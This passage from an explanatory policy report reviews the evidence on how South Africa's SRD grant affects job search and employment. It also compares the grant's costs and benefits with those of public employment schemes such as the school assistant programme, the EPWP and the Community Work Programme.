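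The model also assumes that anyone who wants a job can get one. Unemployed South Africans have no job to give up, so the grant can do little to make them work less, although it could make them search less. The grant can't create vacancies either. In a South African experiment by Banerjee and Sequeira, lower search costs led young job-seekers to search harder at first. When they found no jobs, they started looking closer to home, where jobs were also scarce.

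Theory therefore allows almost any result, and the question has to go to the data.

### How the method works

Researchers estimate the grant's effect on employment with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in employment among recipients with the change among non-recipients. Simply comparing the two groups would be as misleading here as with the Child Support Grant. Suppose 10 in every 100 recipients had a job before the grant and 18 had one afterwards, while the number among non-recipients rose from 10 to 13. Recipients gained 8 and non-recipients gained 3, so the estimated effect is 5 more people in work per 100 recipients. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have gained equally without the grant.

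People started receiving the SRD grant at different times, which complicates the comparison. In the invented example below, a recovering economy adds 3 jobs per 100 people every quarter. In their first quarter on the grant, recipients have 5 more jobs per 100 people than they would have had without it, but in their second quarter they have only 1 more.

| People with a job, per 100 | April–June | July–September | October–December |
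|---|---|---|---|
| Payments began in July | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Payments began in October | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| Never received the grant | 10 | 13 | 16 |

In the last quarter, the October group gained 8 and people who never received the grant gained 3, which correctly gives an estimated effect of 5. Comparing the October group with the July group instead would give 9, because the July group lost 1 as the grant's early effect shrank. Older difference-in-differences methods include comparisons like this one. The staggered version compares new recipients only with people who have never had the grant or have not had it yet. It then averages the results by how long people have been on the grant, which here gives 5 for the first quarter and 1 for the second.

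### The first year of the grant

Bhorat and Köhler applied the staggered method to Stats SA's quarterly labour force survey in *The Labour Market Effects of Cash Transfers to the Unemployed*, a 2024 working paper that became a journal article in 2025. Stats SA normally replaces part of the survey's sample every quarter. During the pandemic its interviewers could not visit people and phoned the same ones each quarter instead, so the researchers could follow individuals from early 2020 to early 2021. The study covered 20,536 adults aged 18 to 59 who had no job and no other grant.

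On average, receiving the SRD grant raised the probability of looking for work by 4.4 percentage points, of trying to start a business by 4.0 points, and of having a job by 6.0 points. About two-thirds of the employment gain was in wage jobs and one-third in self-employment. The gain in informal work was roughly twice the gain in formal work.

The grant raised employment by 9.5 percentage points among people who were already looking for work and by 3.8 points among those who were not. Bhorat and Köhler also checked eight ways of finding work or starting a business, such as asking at workplaces, registering with an agency and waiting at the roadside for casual jobs. The grant clearly increased only two of them. The share of recipients who searched job adverts or the internet rose by 5.5 points, and the share who looked for business assets or applied for a permit rose by 2.8 points. Both activities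 cost money, so these results fit the idea that the grant paid for things people could not otherwise afford.

The employment gain fell from over 9 percentage points in the first quarter of receipt to 2.8 in the second and 0.2 in the third, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on attempts to start a business lasted longer. It grew from 3.5 points in the first quarter to more than 8 in the third, but it had also disappeared after a full year.

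### How far to trust these numbers

The direction of the employment effect is more reliable than its size. The 2023 version of the research, by Bhorat and colleagues, used the same survey, period and method as the later version but found an employment effect of 2.9 points, less than half the later figure. Its estimated effect on job search was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. It also found that the jobs were mostly formal, whereas the later version found they were mostly informal.

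Part of the difference probably comes from people whose payments began in early 2021. The 2023 version left them out of its estimates, and in the later version they have the largest employment effect of any group, at 12.5 points. The survey could follow them for only one quarter of receipt, so they raise the first-quarter average but not the later ones, which makes the fade look steeper than it was. They explain only part of the fade, because the effect also shrank from nearly 8 points to about zero for people whose payments began in the third quarter of 2020.

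For people whose payments began in the second quarter of 2020, the adjusted estimates implausibly show the grant cutting job search by 54 percentage points and employment by 38. Hardly anyone had been paid by then. The survey found 254 people on grants of this type in that quarter, up from 136 before the SRD grant existed, so perhaps a hundred were SRD recipients. This group is so small that it barely affects the overall average, but only its members could have received the grant for a full year by the end of the study. The finding that the effects were still zero after a year therefore depends on the paper's least reliable data.

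#### Who counted as a recipient

The survey had no question about the SRD grant. It asked about the main grants by name and then about any "other" grant, which before 2020 meant only a few small ones. Once SRD payments began, the number of people reporting an "other" grant jumped from about 150 a quarter to more than 1,600, while official records show no growth in the small grants. Bhorat and Köhler therefore treated people who reported an "other" grant as SRD recipients, excluding those who had reported one before the SRD grant started. This is sensible and probably misclassifies few of the people it counts as recipients.

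A bigger problem is that the survey asked only people without a job about grants, so it could not identify recipients who were working. In the March 2021 phone survey, 37% of recipients said they were working. Every recipient the first survey did identify was out of work when they reported the grant, which makes a jump in employment in the first quarter of receipt hard to interpret. The paper defines the outcome as *ever* gaining employment after the grant began, so some of the jobs may have come after the first quarter.

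#### The lockdown and the recovery

The study has data from only one quarter before the grant, January to March 2020. The strict lockdown then destroyed jobs, and some came back as the rules eased. Many informal workers who had lost their income must have turned to the SRD grant. If a hawker applied in July and went back to work in October, her return would look like an effect of the grant, even if she would have gone back without it.

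Bhorat and Köhler took several precautions against this. They adjusted for age, marital status, education, whether people were studying, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Recipients' job prospects were not already changing differently from the comparison group's before payments began, and the results changed little when the researchers used a different comparison group or method of adjustment. But they could not tell from these checks whether someone had an old job or old customers to go back to. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because the people SASSA wrongly refused over old job records had recent experience and may have found work more easily than recipients did.

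#### Whose jobs they were

If a recipient gets a factory job because she could pay for a taxi and arrived first, someone else may miss out on it. When that person is in the comparison group, the method counts the job twice, once as a gain for recipients and once as a loss for non-recipients. A 6-point effect on 6 million recipients would mean 360,000 more of them in work, but the total number of jobs could rise by far less. This matters a lot where jobs are scarce. It applies less to recipients who started selling something, though they may also have taken customers from existing traders.

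UKRI's *Pivoting to cash-based poverty relief during COVID-19*, a page from Britain's public research funder, gives a much larger figure than these papers. It reports that the grant made people 36% more likely to look for work, citing independent research that it does not name. In Bhorat and Köhler's sample, roughly a third of the observations were of people looking for work. On that base, a rise of 4.4 percentage points is a relative increase of about 14%, and the 2023 estimate would be about 3%.

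### After the first year, and after the grant stops

Köhler, Stanwix and Bhorat (2026), in *Cash transfers and labour supply under structural unemployment*, repeated the analysis for 2021 and part of 2022, when the lockdown was looser and caregivers could apply. They also estimated what happened to people who lost the grant. The last column below shows their results, which they summarise in Polity.

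| Effect of receiving the grant, in percentage points | Bhorat and colleagues, 2020–21 | Bhorat and Köhler, 2020–21 | Köhler and colleagues, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for work | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.4 | +3.4 |
| Trying to start a business | +1.2 (borderline) | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Having a job | +2.9 | +6.0 | +2.2 |

The recovery from lockdown may have inflated the 6-point estimate, which would explain the smaller employment effect in 2021–22, although the change in who could apply may also have contributed. The other two estimates, both between 2 and 3 points, are a better guide. At that size, the grant would help one recipient in every 35 to 45 into work, but only briefly. In 2021–22, the effect fell from 2.6 points in the first quarter of receipt to zero by the third.

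Losing the SRD grant hurt people's job search and employment more than receiving it had helped. People who lost it became 7.1 percentage points less likely to look for work and nearly 3 percentage points less likely to have a job. The drop in employment grew over time, until they were less likely to be working than before they first received the grant.

This is hard to reconcile with the fading effect, because if the grant no longer helps anyone's employment after nine months, losing it then should not hurt. Perhaps the money keeps some people in work that they would otherwise have to drop, for instance by paying for the taxi to a part-time job or for the next box of stock. Or perhaps the people who lost the grant were already different. When everyone had to reapply in April 2022, those who didn't may have been the most discouraged, and would also have been giving up on job search. The survey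 question could also make losing the grant look worse than it was. If the researchers again relied on answers that only jobless people gave, the group that lost the grant would exclude anyone who left it because they found a job. Larger losses are a reason to be careful about cutting people off, but they are less certain than the gains.

We can learn little from either study about the grant as SASSA runs it now. In the first year most applicants faced no income test, so finding work did not automatically end anyone's grant. The monthly bank check began in June 2022, near or after the end of the second study's period. A recipient who earns R650 through a bank account now loses the R370 grant, which may well discourage some people from taking a little work or from taking it on the books. The payment also buys less than it used to. Nobody has published an estimate of the grant's effect on work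 since these changes.

### The ceiling

Köhler and colleagues attribute the fade in the grant's effect to a "structural unemployment ceiling." About two-thirds of unemployed South Africans, on a broad definition, are already looking for work. The 2026 figures are similar: 8.6 million of the 13.2 million people who want work and have none are looking for it. Cash can lead some of the other third to start looking and help those already looking to search better, and a few of them find jobs early on. After that, there are too few jobs for more searching to help.

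This is plausible because job-seekers far outnumber openings. If 3.4% of today's 8.2 million recipients began looking for work because of the grant, there would be about 280,000 more job-seekers. Total employment grew by 101,000 in the third quarter of 2026, a fairly good quarter. Employers also hire to replace people who leave, which creates more openings, but 8.6 million people were already competing for them. Similarly, single mothers who qualified for the Child Support Grant looked for work more but were no more likely to have a job five years later.

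Still, the fade alone does not prove a ceiling. The grant might only help people find jobs sooner, in which case the gap would close as non-recipients caught up, even in a good labour market. Or many of the jobs may have been casual and soon ended. A better test would be whether the gains lasted longer in provinces or periods with more vacancies. The ceiling explanation is probably right about South Africa, where so many people have searched for over a year without success, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the state of the labour market, not from the grant studies.

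The limit on employment need not be fixed, because people can also create their own work. Only about a third of South African workers are in informal jobs, compared with an average of 70% in low- and middle-income countries. Bhorat and Köhler attribute the low share to crime, high transport and licensing costs, lack of infrastructure, and rules that restrict where people can trade. The long distances between townships and paying customers make these problems worse. Recipients kept trying to start businesses for months with no lasting effect on employment, which suggests that these obstacles stop people who are willing to try.

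Köhler and colleagues point out that about 15% of South African workers are self-employed, while 30% is at the low end for middle-income countries, and that closing this gap would nearly halve unemployment. It would take about 3.6 million more self-employed people, and 8.6 million people are unemployed. The calculation assumes that every new trader was previously unemployed and that enough customers exist for all of them, but an area where half the adults have no work has few customers to spare. Köhler and colleagues want the government to combine the grant with other help, including business support and the removal of barriers to self-employment.

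### Other people in the household

The SRD grant goes to one person but usually feeds several. Köhler and colleagues studied unemployed adults who lived with a recipient but did not get the grant themselves. When the recipient started looking for work, the others searched slightly less, and when the recipient lost the grant, the others searched more. The effects were larger in households that gained or lost more than one grant.

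The researchers see this drop in job search as a reasonable response to having a little more money, though a critic of grants could call it dependency. If one adult's search costs R200 a month in fares and rarely leads to a job, a household might sensibly stop paying for it once there is less pressure to find income. Which description fits better depends on whether the abandoned search would have led to a job, and with so few vacancies, it usually would not have.

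The spillover means that the 3.4-point increase in job search overstates the effect on households as a whole. It is unclear by how much, though Köhler and colleagues describe the spillovers as small.

Researchers disagree about the same question for the much larger old-age grant. *Unintended labour supply effects of cash transfer programmes* (2013) found that working-age adults who lived with a pensioner were less likely to find a job if unemployed and more likely to lose one if employed. Ardington and colleagues, whose 2009 study Bhorat and Köhler cite, found that pensions raised employment once they included family members who had moved away for work. The pension helped some of them to leave. Surveys that cover only the people living with a recipient miss anyone who used the money to move away for work, so the SRD spillover estimates may also leave out part of the benefit.

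### A claim that the grant makes people poorer

By contrast, the economists Lateef Bello and Dorah Dubihlela estimate in two 2026 papers that the SRD grant reduces household income by 55.1% and makes households more likely to go short of food. They attribute the fall in income to families relying on the grant and neglecting other ways of making a living. Siyanda Baduza and Kelle Howson, who worked on the 2024 survey of people who missed out on the grant, criticise both papers in Econ3x3's *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (2026).

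The estimate is suspiciously large. A household on R3,000 a month would end up 55% poorer because of a R350 grant only if it gave up about R2,000 in other income to get it, and very few families would do that.

Baduza and Howson's main objection is that Bello and Dubihlela have cause and effect the wrong way round. Suppose a household has R6,000 a month, of which R4,000 is the father's wage. He loses his job, applies for the SRD grant and gets R350. The household's income has fallen by 61%, to R2,350, in the same period that the grant arrived. The grant did not cause the fall, which would have been 67% without it.

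Bello and Dubihlela used fixed effects, a method that follows the same household over time and so removes the influence of anything about it that stays the same. It can't remove the effect of a job loss, because that is a change. Their data also came from the General Household Survey, which interviews different households each year. They matched households by age, province and size, and treated each match as one household whose grant status had changed. Matched households can still easily differ in whether anyone has lost a job, or has a bank account or a phone to apply with.

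The critics also said that Bello and Dubihlela misread the survey's lowest band of total household spending as spending on basic goods. The pair therefore reported that the grant shifted spending towards necessities, when their figures showed only that recipients spent less overall. The critics also noted that the survey asks only whether someone receives the grant, which is hard to answer for a person whom SASSA approves one month and refuses the next. Bello and Dubihlela wrote that their findings were correlational, not causal, but they still warned policymakers about the grant's unintended consequences. They had not replied to the criticism when Econ3x3 published it.

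Baduza and Howson are right about the central point, but they go too far in saying that grant status changes only because a person's income has changed. Their own survey found many people who lost the grant through wrong refusals and failed identity checks. Millions also gained or lost it because the government changed the rules, starting the grant in 2020, letting it lapse in April 2021 and extending it to caregivers that August. Such changes are useful for estimating the grant's effects because they depend little on any one household's circumstances, and Köhler and colleagues based their estimates on changes in eligibility.

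The two papers also don't show that the grant is too small to improve people's lives much, although the critics read them that way. If the papers can't show that the grant makes people hungrier, they can't show how much hunger it prevents. They do show that the money goes to households much poorer than average, which is some evidence against the government's claims that payments to people who don't qualify are widespread.

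### Local traders

The grant pays 8.2 million recipients R370 a month each, about R3 billion in total, and they spend much of it on food. Some of that must reach street traders and small township shops, but there is little evidence of how much. Bhorat and Köhler cite two qualitative studies, by Plagerson and others in 2023 and Venter and others in 2024, in which recipients used the grant to pay for job search and some bought equipment for work. These studies show that the grant can help someone start trading, but they can't show whether traders in general sell more because of it.

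UKRI credits the grant with stimulating local economies but does not estimate the size of the effect. Any boost depends on where people shop. Recipients without a bank account now collect their money at a supermarket chain, and many probably buy their groceries there.

If traders do gain, the studies of recipients will miss some of the resulting jobs. A shopkeeper who sells more maize meal on grant days might hire a neighbour to help, and that neighbour may well not receive the grant. In a difference-in-differences study, that job would raise employment in the comparison group and make the grant look less effective.

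## Public employment programmes: paying people to work

When there are too few jobs, the state can hire some jobseekers itself. South Africa has done this since 2004, and its largest scheme has placed young people as assistants in about 23,000 schools since 2020. They earn around R4,000 a month, almost eleven times the SRD grant. Many jobless people would prefer such a job to a grant, as the Jeppestown residents did in 2020. But each job costs the state 11 or 12 times as much as a grant, and in 2026 the government cut nearly all the money for the school scheme.

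### Four programmes

| Programme | Who gets the work | Hours and length | Pay | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded Public Works Programme (EPWP) | Unemployed adults | Fixed contracts, which public bodies can extend | At least R12.75 an hour in 2022, 55% of the national minimum wage | Infrastructure, waste collection and other local services |
| Community Work Programme | Unemployed people in poor communities | About two days a week, ongoing | A stipend below the minimum wage | Looking after the neighbourhood |
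| School assistants | People aged 18 to 35 who live near the school | Five to eight months | About R4,000 a month | Classroom help, reading, sport, repairs |
| Social Employment Fund | Unemployed people, through non-profit organisations | Part-time, in funding rounds | About R16,000 per place in the first phase, including running costs | Care, safety, food growing, early learning, public art |

Departments, provinces and municipalities each run their own part of the EPWP. The hourly rate in the table comes from *Stimulus effects of a large public employment programme* (Bassier and Budlender, 2024). In Durban, participants help with community safety, public health, sanitation and waste (SAnews, *eThekwini extends EPWP contracts*, 2026). The city extended their contracts by six months in July 2026 at a cost of R53.5 million, of which only R7.5 million came from the national EPWP grant. The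 public works minister, Dean Macpherson, allotted about R6.4 billion to transfers, which include that grant and support for the department's other entities (*Public Works and Infrastructure Dept Budget Vote 2026/27*, 2026).

The Community Work Programme began in 2010 and targets the poorest (South African Government, *Minister Thembi Nkadimeng presents Community Work Programme review*, 2023). It employed more than 255,000 people when the Department of Cooperative Governance, which runs it, decided to end the contracts of everyone over 55. The department's reason was that National Treasury had cut its budget (The Citizen, *Cogta says it had no choice but to end contracts*). More than 67,000 people would have lost their places (eNCA, *Cosatu rejects the planned 67,000 job cuts*). Those over 60 could have claimed the old-age grant, but someone of 57 would have had only the SRD grant. The minister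 withdrew the order in February 2025 (South African Government, *Minister Velenkosini Hlabisa on return to work for CWP workers*, 2025). Participants have also demanded the minimum wage, and the government responded by reviewing its public employment schemes (Sidimba, *Government takes action on Community Work Programme amid national minimum wage demands*, 2025).

The Presidency set up the Presidential Employment Stimulus in 2020 to protect livelihoods during the pandemic, and has continued it since. It had created more than 2.5 million "work and livelihood opportunities" by October 2026, according to *Designing the Bridge to Earning* (Sekonyela and Kubheka, 2026). That total includes financial support to various sectors, and most of the jobs were temporary. The stimulus had received R42 billion by March 2024, according to The Conversation's *South Africa has spent billions in 4 years to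 create jobs*. School assistants made up three-quarters of the jobs it had created by 2023, according to allAfrica's *The Presidential Employment Stimulus Has Been a Huge Success* (2023).

The school scheme, officially the Basic Education Employment Initiative, has had five phases, and the fifth ended in November 2025. Treasury paid for the first four. The Unemployment Insurance Fund provided R4 billion for the fifth, so contributions from formal workers paid for jobs for young people, many of whom had never had the chance to contribute. The fund then refused to release more money until auditors had finished reviewing phase five. The 2026 budget cut the scheme's allocation from R5.6 billion to R340 million, which covers administration but no posts, according to *Eastern Cape teacher assistants left without income after contract ends* (Ntsaluba, 2026). Kate Philip, who leads the stimulus,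 told Ntsaluba that it was too late to move money to the scheme this financial year.

The Social Employment Fund is also part of the stimulus. The state-owned Industrial Development Corporation manages it and pays non-profit organisations to hire people for work that serves "the common good" (Presidential Employment Stimulus, *Supporting Social Employment*, 2021). The first phase spent R800 million through 28 organisations on 50,000 places, or R16,000 per place, according to Engineering News' *The IDC's drive to create impactful job opportunities for communities*. The fund had reached more than 100,000 people in just over two years, with each project hiring at least 1,000, according to the Western Cape Economic Development Partnership's *Local Economic Development programme*. Its fourth round opened in November 2025 with a workshop described in Bizcommunity's *Reflect. Reconnect. Reimagine*,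 so the fund was still running when the school scheme stopped.

### The cost of a year's work

In phase five, stipends for close to 200,000 school assistants cost R795 million a month, according to the Department of Basic Education's *Basic Education on conclusion of Phase V* (2025). That is about R3,975 a month each, or R47,700 for a full year.

Training and administration cost extra. Daily Maverick (2023) put average spending at about R6 billion a phase. Phases two and three together employed about 270,000 people for ten months, so at that average a year of work for one person cost about R53,000. The whole scheme cost R31.3 billion for 1.4 million placements, or R22,400 each. If the average contract lasted five and a half months, that is R49,000 a year, close enough to the first estimate to suggest that the range is right.

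The SRD grant costs R4,440 per person per year, so employing one school assistant for a year costs as much as giving the grant to 11 or 12 people. Giving all 8.2 million SRD recipients such a job would cost about R400 billion a year, compared with the R290 billion the government spends on all its grants.

The 1.4 million figure is the number of placements, not people. More than 320,000 people took part in the first phase, according to Youth Capital's *Make public employment work*, and 270,000 in the second. The second group went straight into the third phase without reapplying, so the 1.4 million includes them twice. About 255,000 people joined in 2023 and close to 200,000 in 2025. That makes roughly a million people, or fewer if many of those hired in 2025 had worked in the scheme before.

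A wage supports more people than its earner, which narrows the gap between wages and grants. In Bassier and Budlender's small survey of participants, about 60% were the only earners in their households. Suppose an assistant on R4,000 a month supports three relatives who have no other income. Each of the four then has R1,000, a little above the food poverty line of R868. For about the same money, the state could pay 12 SRD grants, which would bring 12 people with no income up to 43% of that line. The 12 grants would reduce the total monthly shortfall in food money by R4,440, and the wage would reduce it by R3,472. Grants still do more against hunger, but by a much smaller margin than 12 to 1. The wage compares less well if the assistant's family already had an income, which the selection rules make fairly likely.

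Treasury has had some room to pay for both. In the October 2026 medium-term budget, it cut this year's grant spending by R3 billion because fewer people were receiving grants than projected, according to GroundUp's *10 key takeaways from the budget speech* (2026). That would have paid the stipends of 125,000 school assistants for six months.

### What schools gained

A grant buys no work, so a fair comparison has to subtract the value of what the participants did. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Limpopo province, which Ardington (2023), in *Youth employment programmes have the potential to meaningfully impact learning outcomes*, describes. Researchers at the University of Cape Town divided 120 no-fee schools at random into three groups:

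- One group got workbooks, teacher guides and other materials in Sepedi, the children's language, from the non-profit Funda Wande.
- Another got the same materials plus a trained assistant in each classroom.
- The third carried on as usual.

The researchers tested about 2,400 children in grade 1 and again a year later, after six school terms of the programme. Children with assistants and materials were 0.5 standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary schools in both reading and mathematics, which Ardington equates to about 1.25 years of ordinary schooling. Children with materials alone were ahead by 0.2 standard deviations in reading and 0.26 in mathematics. In ordinary schools, 22% of children could read 40 words a minute, the official grade 2 benchmark, compared with 32% with materials alone and 39% with both.

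Roughly half of the gain therefore came from the materials. The assistants themselves contributed 0.24 to 0.3 standard deviations, or about seven to nine months of schooling. At the state scheme's rates, employing an assistant for a year and a half costs around R75,000, or about R1,900 a pupil in a class of 40, before training and support. The state spends many times that on each pupil for a year of ordinary schooling. If every school assistant did as well as the ones in Limpopo, the work would probably be worth more than its price, and the comparison with 12 grants would look quite different.

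Assistants in the state scheme probably do not do as well as those in the Funda Wande trial. Ntsaluba lists the trial among the evidence for the state scheme, but Funda Wande chose its assistants carefully, trained them, and gave them ongoing support and good materials. Ardington wrote in 2023 that nobody had evaluated the state scheme's effect on learning. About a third of the scheme's assistants in phases two and three did general tasks such as maintenance. In the Eastern Cape in 2025, just over half of the 28,709 posts involved teaching or pupil support. The posts started in June, halfway through the school year, and ended by the end of November.

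The direct evidence on the state scheme is much weaker. In a national survey, 96% of school managers said that assistants had significantly reduced teachers' workloads. The figure comes from a review by the Binding Constraints Lab, which helps the scheme and also funds the newsroom that reported it. Managers are unlikely to criticise staff they get for free, though it would be surprising if a dozen extra adults in a school made no difference. A senior official also presented early-grade test results that had improved between mid-2025 and mid-2026. But there were no comparison schools, and the assistants had been gone for half a year by the second test, so the improvement could have many causes.

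The Lab has proposed a smaller sixth phase, in which 80,000 assistants would work only on reading and arithmetic from grade R (the reception year) to grade 3, with tests of individual pupils. This is close to what worked in Limpopo. It would also produce the evaluation the scheme has lacked through five phases.

### Spending in local shops

Supporters of public employment also argue that participants create work for other people by spending their wages in poor areas. In their *Stimulus Evaluation Review* (2021), Bassier and Budlender identified the school scheme and the 2020 grant top-ups as good opportunities to measure this effect. They later measured it for the school scheme.

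Their data came from the loyalty cards of one of the country's largest supermarket chains. They matched the encrypted identity numbers of 121,449 assistants from phase two with the chain's weekly sales records. They used difference-in-differences to compare the assistants with a random sample of customers who shopped in the same areas and at the same kind of store. The two groups' spending had moved in parallel before the payments began.

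Assistants' spending at the chain rose by 15% when the payments began and stayed up while they lasted. It was still about 4% higher after the contracts ended. Non-food spending rose by 24% on average, more than food spending. Purchases of home appliances rose by 51% and electronics by 63%, from a low base.

The extra spending at the chain came to R7.7 million a month, of which about R5.5 million became wages and profits in South Africa. Scaling this up to all the shops participants used, Bassier and Budlender estimate that the spending added R38 million a month to domestic income. Half of that went to wages, including R13 million in the local area.

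These sums are small compared with the stipends, which were about R1 billion a month. The estimate covers only the first round of spending, so it leaves out what newly hired shop workers go on to spend. Loyalty card data also miss money that an assistant gives to her mother, who then shops with her own card. The data can overstate spending too, because an assistant who takes over the family shopping will seem to be spending more even if the household is not. The scaling-up is the least reliable step because it relies on a WhatsApp spending diary, for which the researchers prompted 31,250 participants and got usable answers from 205. Bassier and Budlender call the larger figures tentative.

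The 15% figure is solid, but the R38 million is a rough guess. Neither is a reason to prefer public employment to cash grants, because people spend grants in shops too. The strongest evidence the pair cite on local spending comes from a cash transfer experiment in rural Kenya, which gave $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households and raised total local spending by about 2.5 times the amount paid out.

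### After the contract ends

Nobody has shown that working as a school assistant helps people find work later. The Eastern Cape education department has not disclosed how many of its 28,709 assistants from 2025 now have permanent jobs. Bassier and Budlender leave open whether the 4% rise in spending after the contracts came from some assistants finding work or from savings.

*Evaluating Labor Market Outcomes of Education Assistance Programme*, a study in preparation by Hompashe, Burger and Malindi, should show whether better placements lead to more jobs. The scheme considered only applicants who lived within 8 kilometres of a school and ranked them by their results in matric, the school-leaving exam. Good candidates often lived near several schools, and which one took them was more or less random. The researchers plan to compare participants placed in schools that offered good experience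 and were willing to write reference letters with participants placed elsewhere. Because everyone in the comparison took part in the scheme, the study will not show whether taking part is better than staying at home.

Most of the people Ntsaluba interviewed were out of work again. Nkululeko Diba, who is 32 and never finished school, had been unemployed for years before he spent six months supporting English teaching. He has applied for every kind of job since. Two other former assistants were starting charcoal businesses, one of them with skills from a government entrepreneurship course. Four or five interviews cannot replace an evaluation, but they fit what one would expect where jobs are so scarce that six months' experience mainly changes who gets hired first.

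Another unknown is how many ordinary jobs the programmes displace. Durban extended its EPWP contracts to keep critical municipal services going, which suggests that participants are doing work the city would otherwise have to give to regular staff. Municipalities have a good reason to use EPWP workers this way, since they can hire them for little more than half the minimum wage. Schools may be in a similar position. One principal in Makhanda told Ntsaluba that the assistants had been very valuable because the school was short of teachers. The assistants took someone's job only if the state would otherwise have filled those posts. South Africa's budgets make it more likely that the school posts would have stayed empty, but no one has measured this.

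Public employment programmes need not hurt private employers. Bassier and Budlender cite a study of India's rural jobs scheme, the largest in the world, in which random changes to how the scheme ran raised earnings outside it by increasing private wages and employment. India's scheme offers unskilled rural work, so the result may not carry over to classroom assistants.

### Who gets a place

In 2022 about 4.7 million people aged 15 to 34 were unemployed. The school scheme employed 270,000 young people, or one for every 17 who were unemployed, but this was nearly 6% of all employment among young people. The scheme now employs no one. To fill the gap, the government is relying partly on the National Youth Service, which pays young people to do community work. It has provided 138,056 places since it began and planned to recruit 100,000 more in 2026, according to The Presidency (2026).

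School assistant jobs attract many applicants for each place, and the selection rules favour the better educated. The scheme ranks applicants on their matric results and, for classroom roles, gives priority to people with a diploma or a degree. This is sensible for teaching children to read, but the people who need income most tend to miss out. The rules on returning have also changed with each phase. Phase two assistants moved automatically to the next phase, phase four barred everyone who had taken part before, and phase five let them return. Barring past participants is fairer to those still waiting, but schools lose people they have only just trained.

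Letting local officials choose participants, instead of using fixed rules, invites patronage. Where half the adults are out of work, a place on a public works project is valuable, and officials can expect something in return, such as a vote or a share of the pay. Durban extended its contracts shortly before local elections. The city said it did so to keep services running, and nothing suggests that it chose participants for their politics, but a mayor facing an election would be reluctant to let such contracts lapse.

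Mismanagement is easier to document. The Auditor-General's findings for 2021/22 and 2022/23 led Durban to tighten its checks on payments to dead people, to "ghost" participants who did no work and to people with other government jobs. The city says it has found no such cases this financial year. Macpherson has repeatedly raised the problem of ghost employees and irregular contracts while in office, according to SAnews' *DPWI reforms aimed at better life for all* (2026). In July 2026 he launched a new part of the EPWP in Limpopo, the Working on Infrastructure Programme. It is too new to judge, but South African Government's *Minister Dean Macpherson launches Limpopo rollout of Working on Infrastructure Programme* (2026) presents it as fulfilling his pledge to rid the EPWP of corruption and give participants a route to permanent jobs.

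The weakness of the Community Work Programme was instead its layers of intermediaries. Corruption Watch's *More about CWP, Mvula Trust and the probe* describes how the department used a tender to hire lead agents, who brought in provincial agents, who then brought in local ones with the help of municipalities. Every layer took a fee or had a chance to, and the department was far removed from the people doing the work. The department has since begun running the programme directly, according to the South African Government's *Minister Thembi Nkadimeng welcomes work done to ensure effective and efficient functioning*.

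The school scheme looks fairly clean by comparison. People applied on one national online platform, and the published criteria left local officials less to decide. The department reports "zero payment failures" in phase five, though it admits in the same statement that administrative problems briefly affected the stipends.

### The case for work

Sekonyela and Kubheka give the fullest recent defence of these programmes. Both have a stake in them. Sekonyela works for Harambee, a non-profit whose platform took the school scheme's applications, and Kubheka heads the agency that leads the National Youth Service. They argue that South Africans wrongly treat a permanent private job as the only real kind, when most young people get by on short contracts, informal earnings, studying and caring for relatives. They say that even with fast growth, the economy won't provide jobs for everyone soon. A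 public job, they argue, gives people an income, a work record and a chance to show what they can do, and gives communities services they value.

People without work lose more than money, and a grant makes up only for the money. Diba told Ntsaluba that he has had "no direction" since his contract ended, and a grant of R370 would not fix that. The work is often needed, too. The Social Employment Fund's 2025 call for projects, listed by fundsforNGOs, included early childhood care, preventing gender-based violence, growing food and helping people get online. There is little profit in these, so private firms will not provide them to people who can't pay.

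There is almost no evidence that these programmes act as a "bridge" to later earning. If few jobs are available afterwards, the case for the programmes has to rest on the work done and the wages paid while they last. Contracts of five or six months make sense if the aim is to give as many people as possible a first job on their CV, but much less sense if it is to teach children to read or give an unemployed man of 32 something to do.

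The Community Work Programme's pattern of part-time, open-ended work fits the second aim better. At the school assistants' rate of pay, two days a week would come to about R1,600 a month, still nearly twice the food poverty line. Each place would cost about R19,200 a year, as much as four or five SRD grants instead of 11 or 12, so the same budget would employ two and a half times as many people. The drawback is that this closely resembles a permanent government job at low pay, which is why participants ask for better wages and Treasury keeps trying to shrink the programme.

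### Cash with help added

A government could also keep the grant and add training, help finding a job, public work or support for a small business, an approach known as cash-plus. Leila Patel, a professor of social development at the University of Johannesburg, argues for it in Down To Earth's *Can South Africa's social grants help people make a better life?*. She cites evidence from 104 programmes around the world that combining cash with livelihood support produced a net gain of $4 to $5, apparently for every dollar spent.

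That figure is for the whole package. Measuring what the "plus" adds requires comparing people who got cash and help with people who got only cash, and South Africa has hardly any such evidence. Patel's own research shows what people do with cash alone. In 2021 about a quarter of grant recipients did some informal work, such as selling goods, sewing, repairs or running a tavern. One man started a stall with R150 from his son's Child Support Grant and R300 from a moneylender. Two caregivers pooled their grants to buy chickens, which they plucked and sold on the days other people's grants arrived, and said they doubled their money.

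Almost none of them had help from the state. Most relied on relatives or informal loans, and one got technical advice from the agriculture department in a single visit. They faced the obstacles that a "plus" is supposed to remove, including crime, transport costs, childcare and a lack of credit. The stories show that some recipients would use such help, but not how many, because people who tried to start something and failed are less likely to appear in them, and about four in ten caregivers on the Child Support Grant did nothing to earn a living.

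Two South African schemes come close to testing the "plus" by itself. One is the reference-letter experiment that raised women's employment, which cost very little. The other is Jobs Boost, a R300 million government fund that pays its partners 80% of their money only after they have placed young people in lasting formal jobs. It had enrolled 9,174 people by March 2026, according to The Presidency, which calls the results extraordinary. If the whole fund is paid out, it will have cost nearly R33,000 per person enrolled, about as much as seven years of the SRD grant. Paying for results keeps partners from claiming money for training that doesn't lead to jobs, but it also gives them a reason to enrol people who would have found work anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many such people were enrolled.

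The government wants to tie the SRD grant to job search, but Patel opposes forcing recipients to look for work, arguing that compulsion makes no sense when unemployment is this high. The grant's present rules also make it hard to combine the cash with the kind of help she favours. A recipient who accepted even two days a week of public work at the school assistants' rate would fail the bank check and lose the grant.

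## The cost of the grants and the plan for a permanent income grant

Letting people keep the SRD grant while doing a little paid work, making the bank check fairer and raising the payment would all cost money. National Treasury usually answers that the country cannot afford such changes. That answer is more convincing for some proposals than for others, because their costs range from about R2 billion to more than R300 billion a year.

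### What the government spends now

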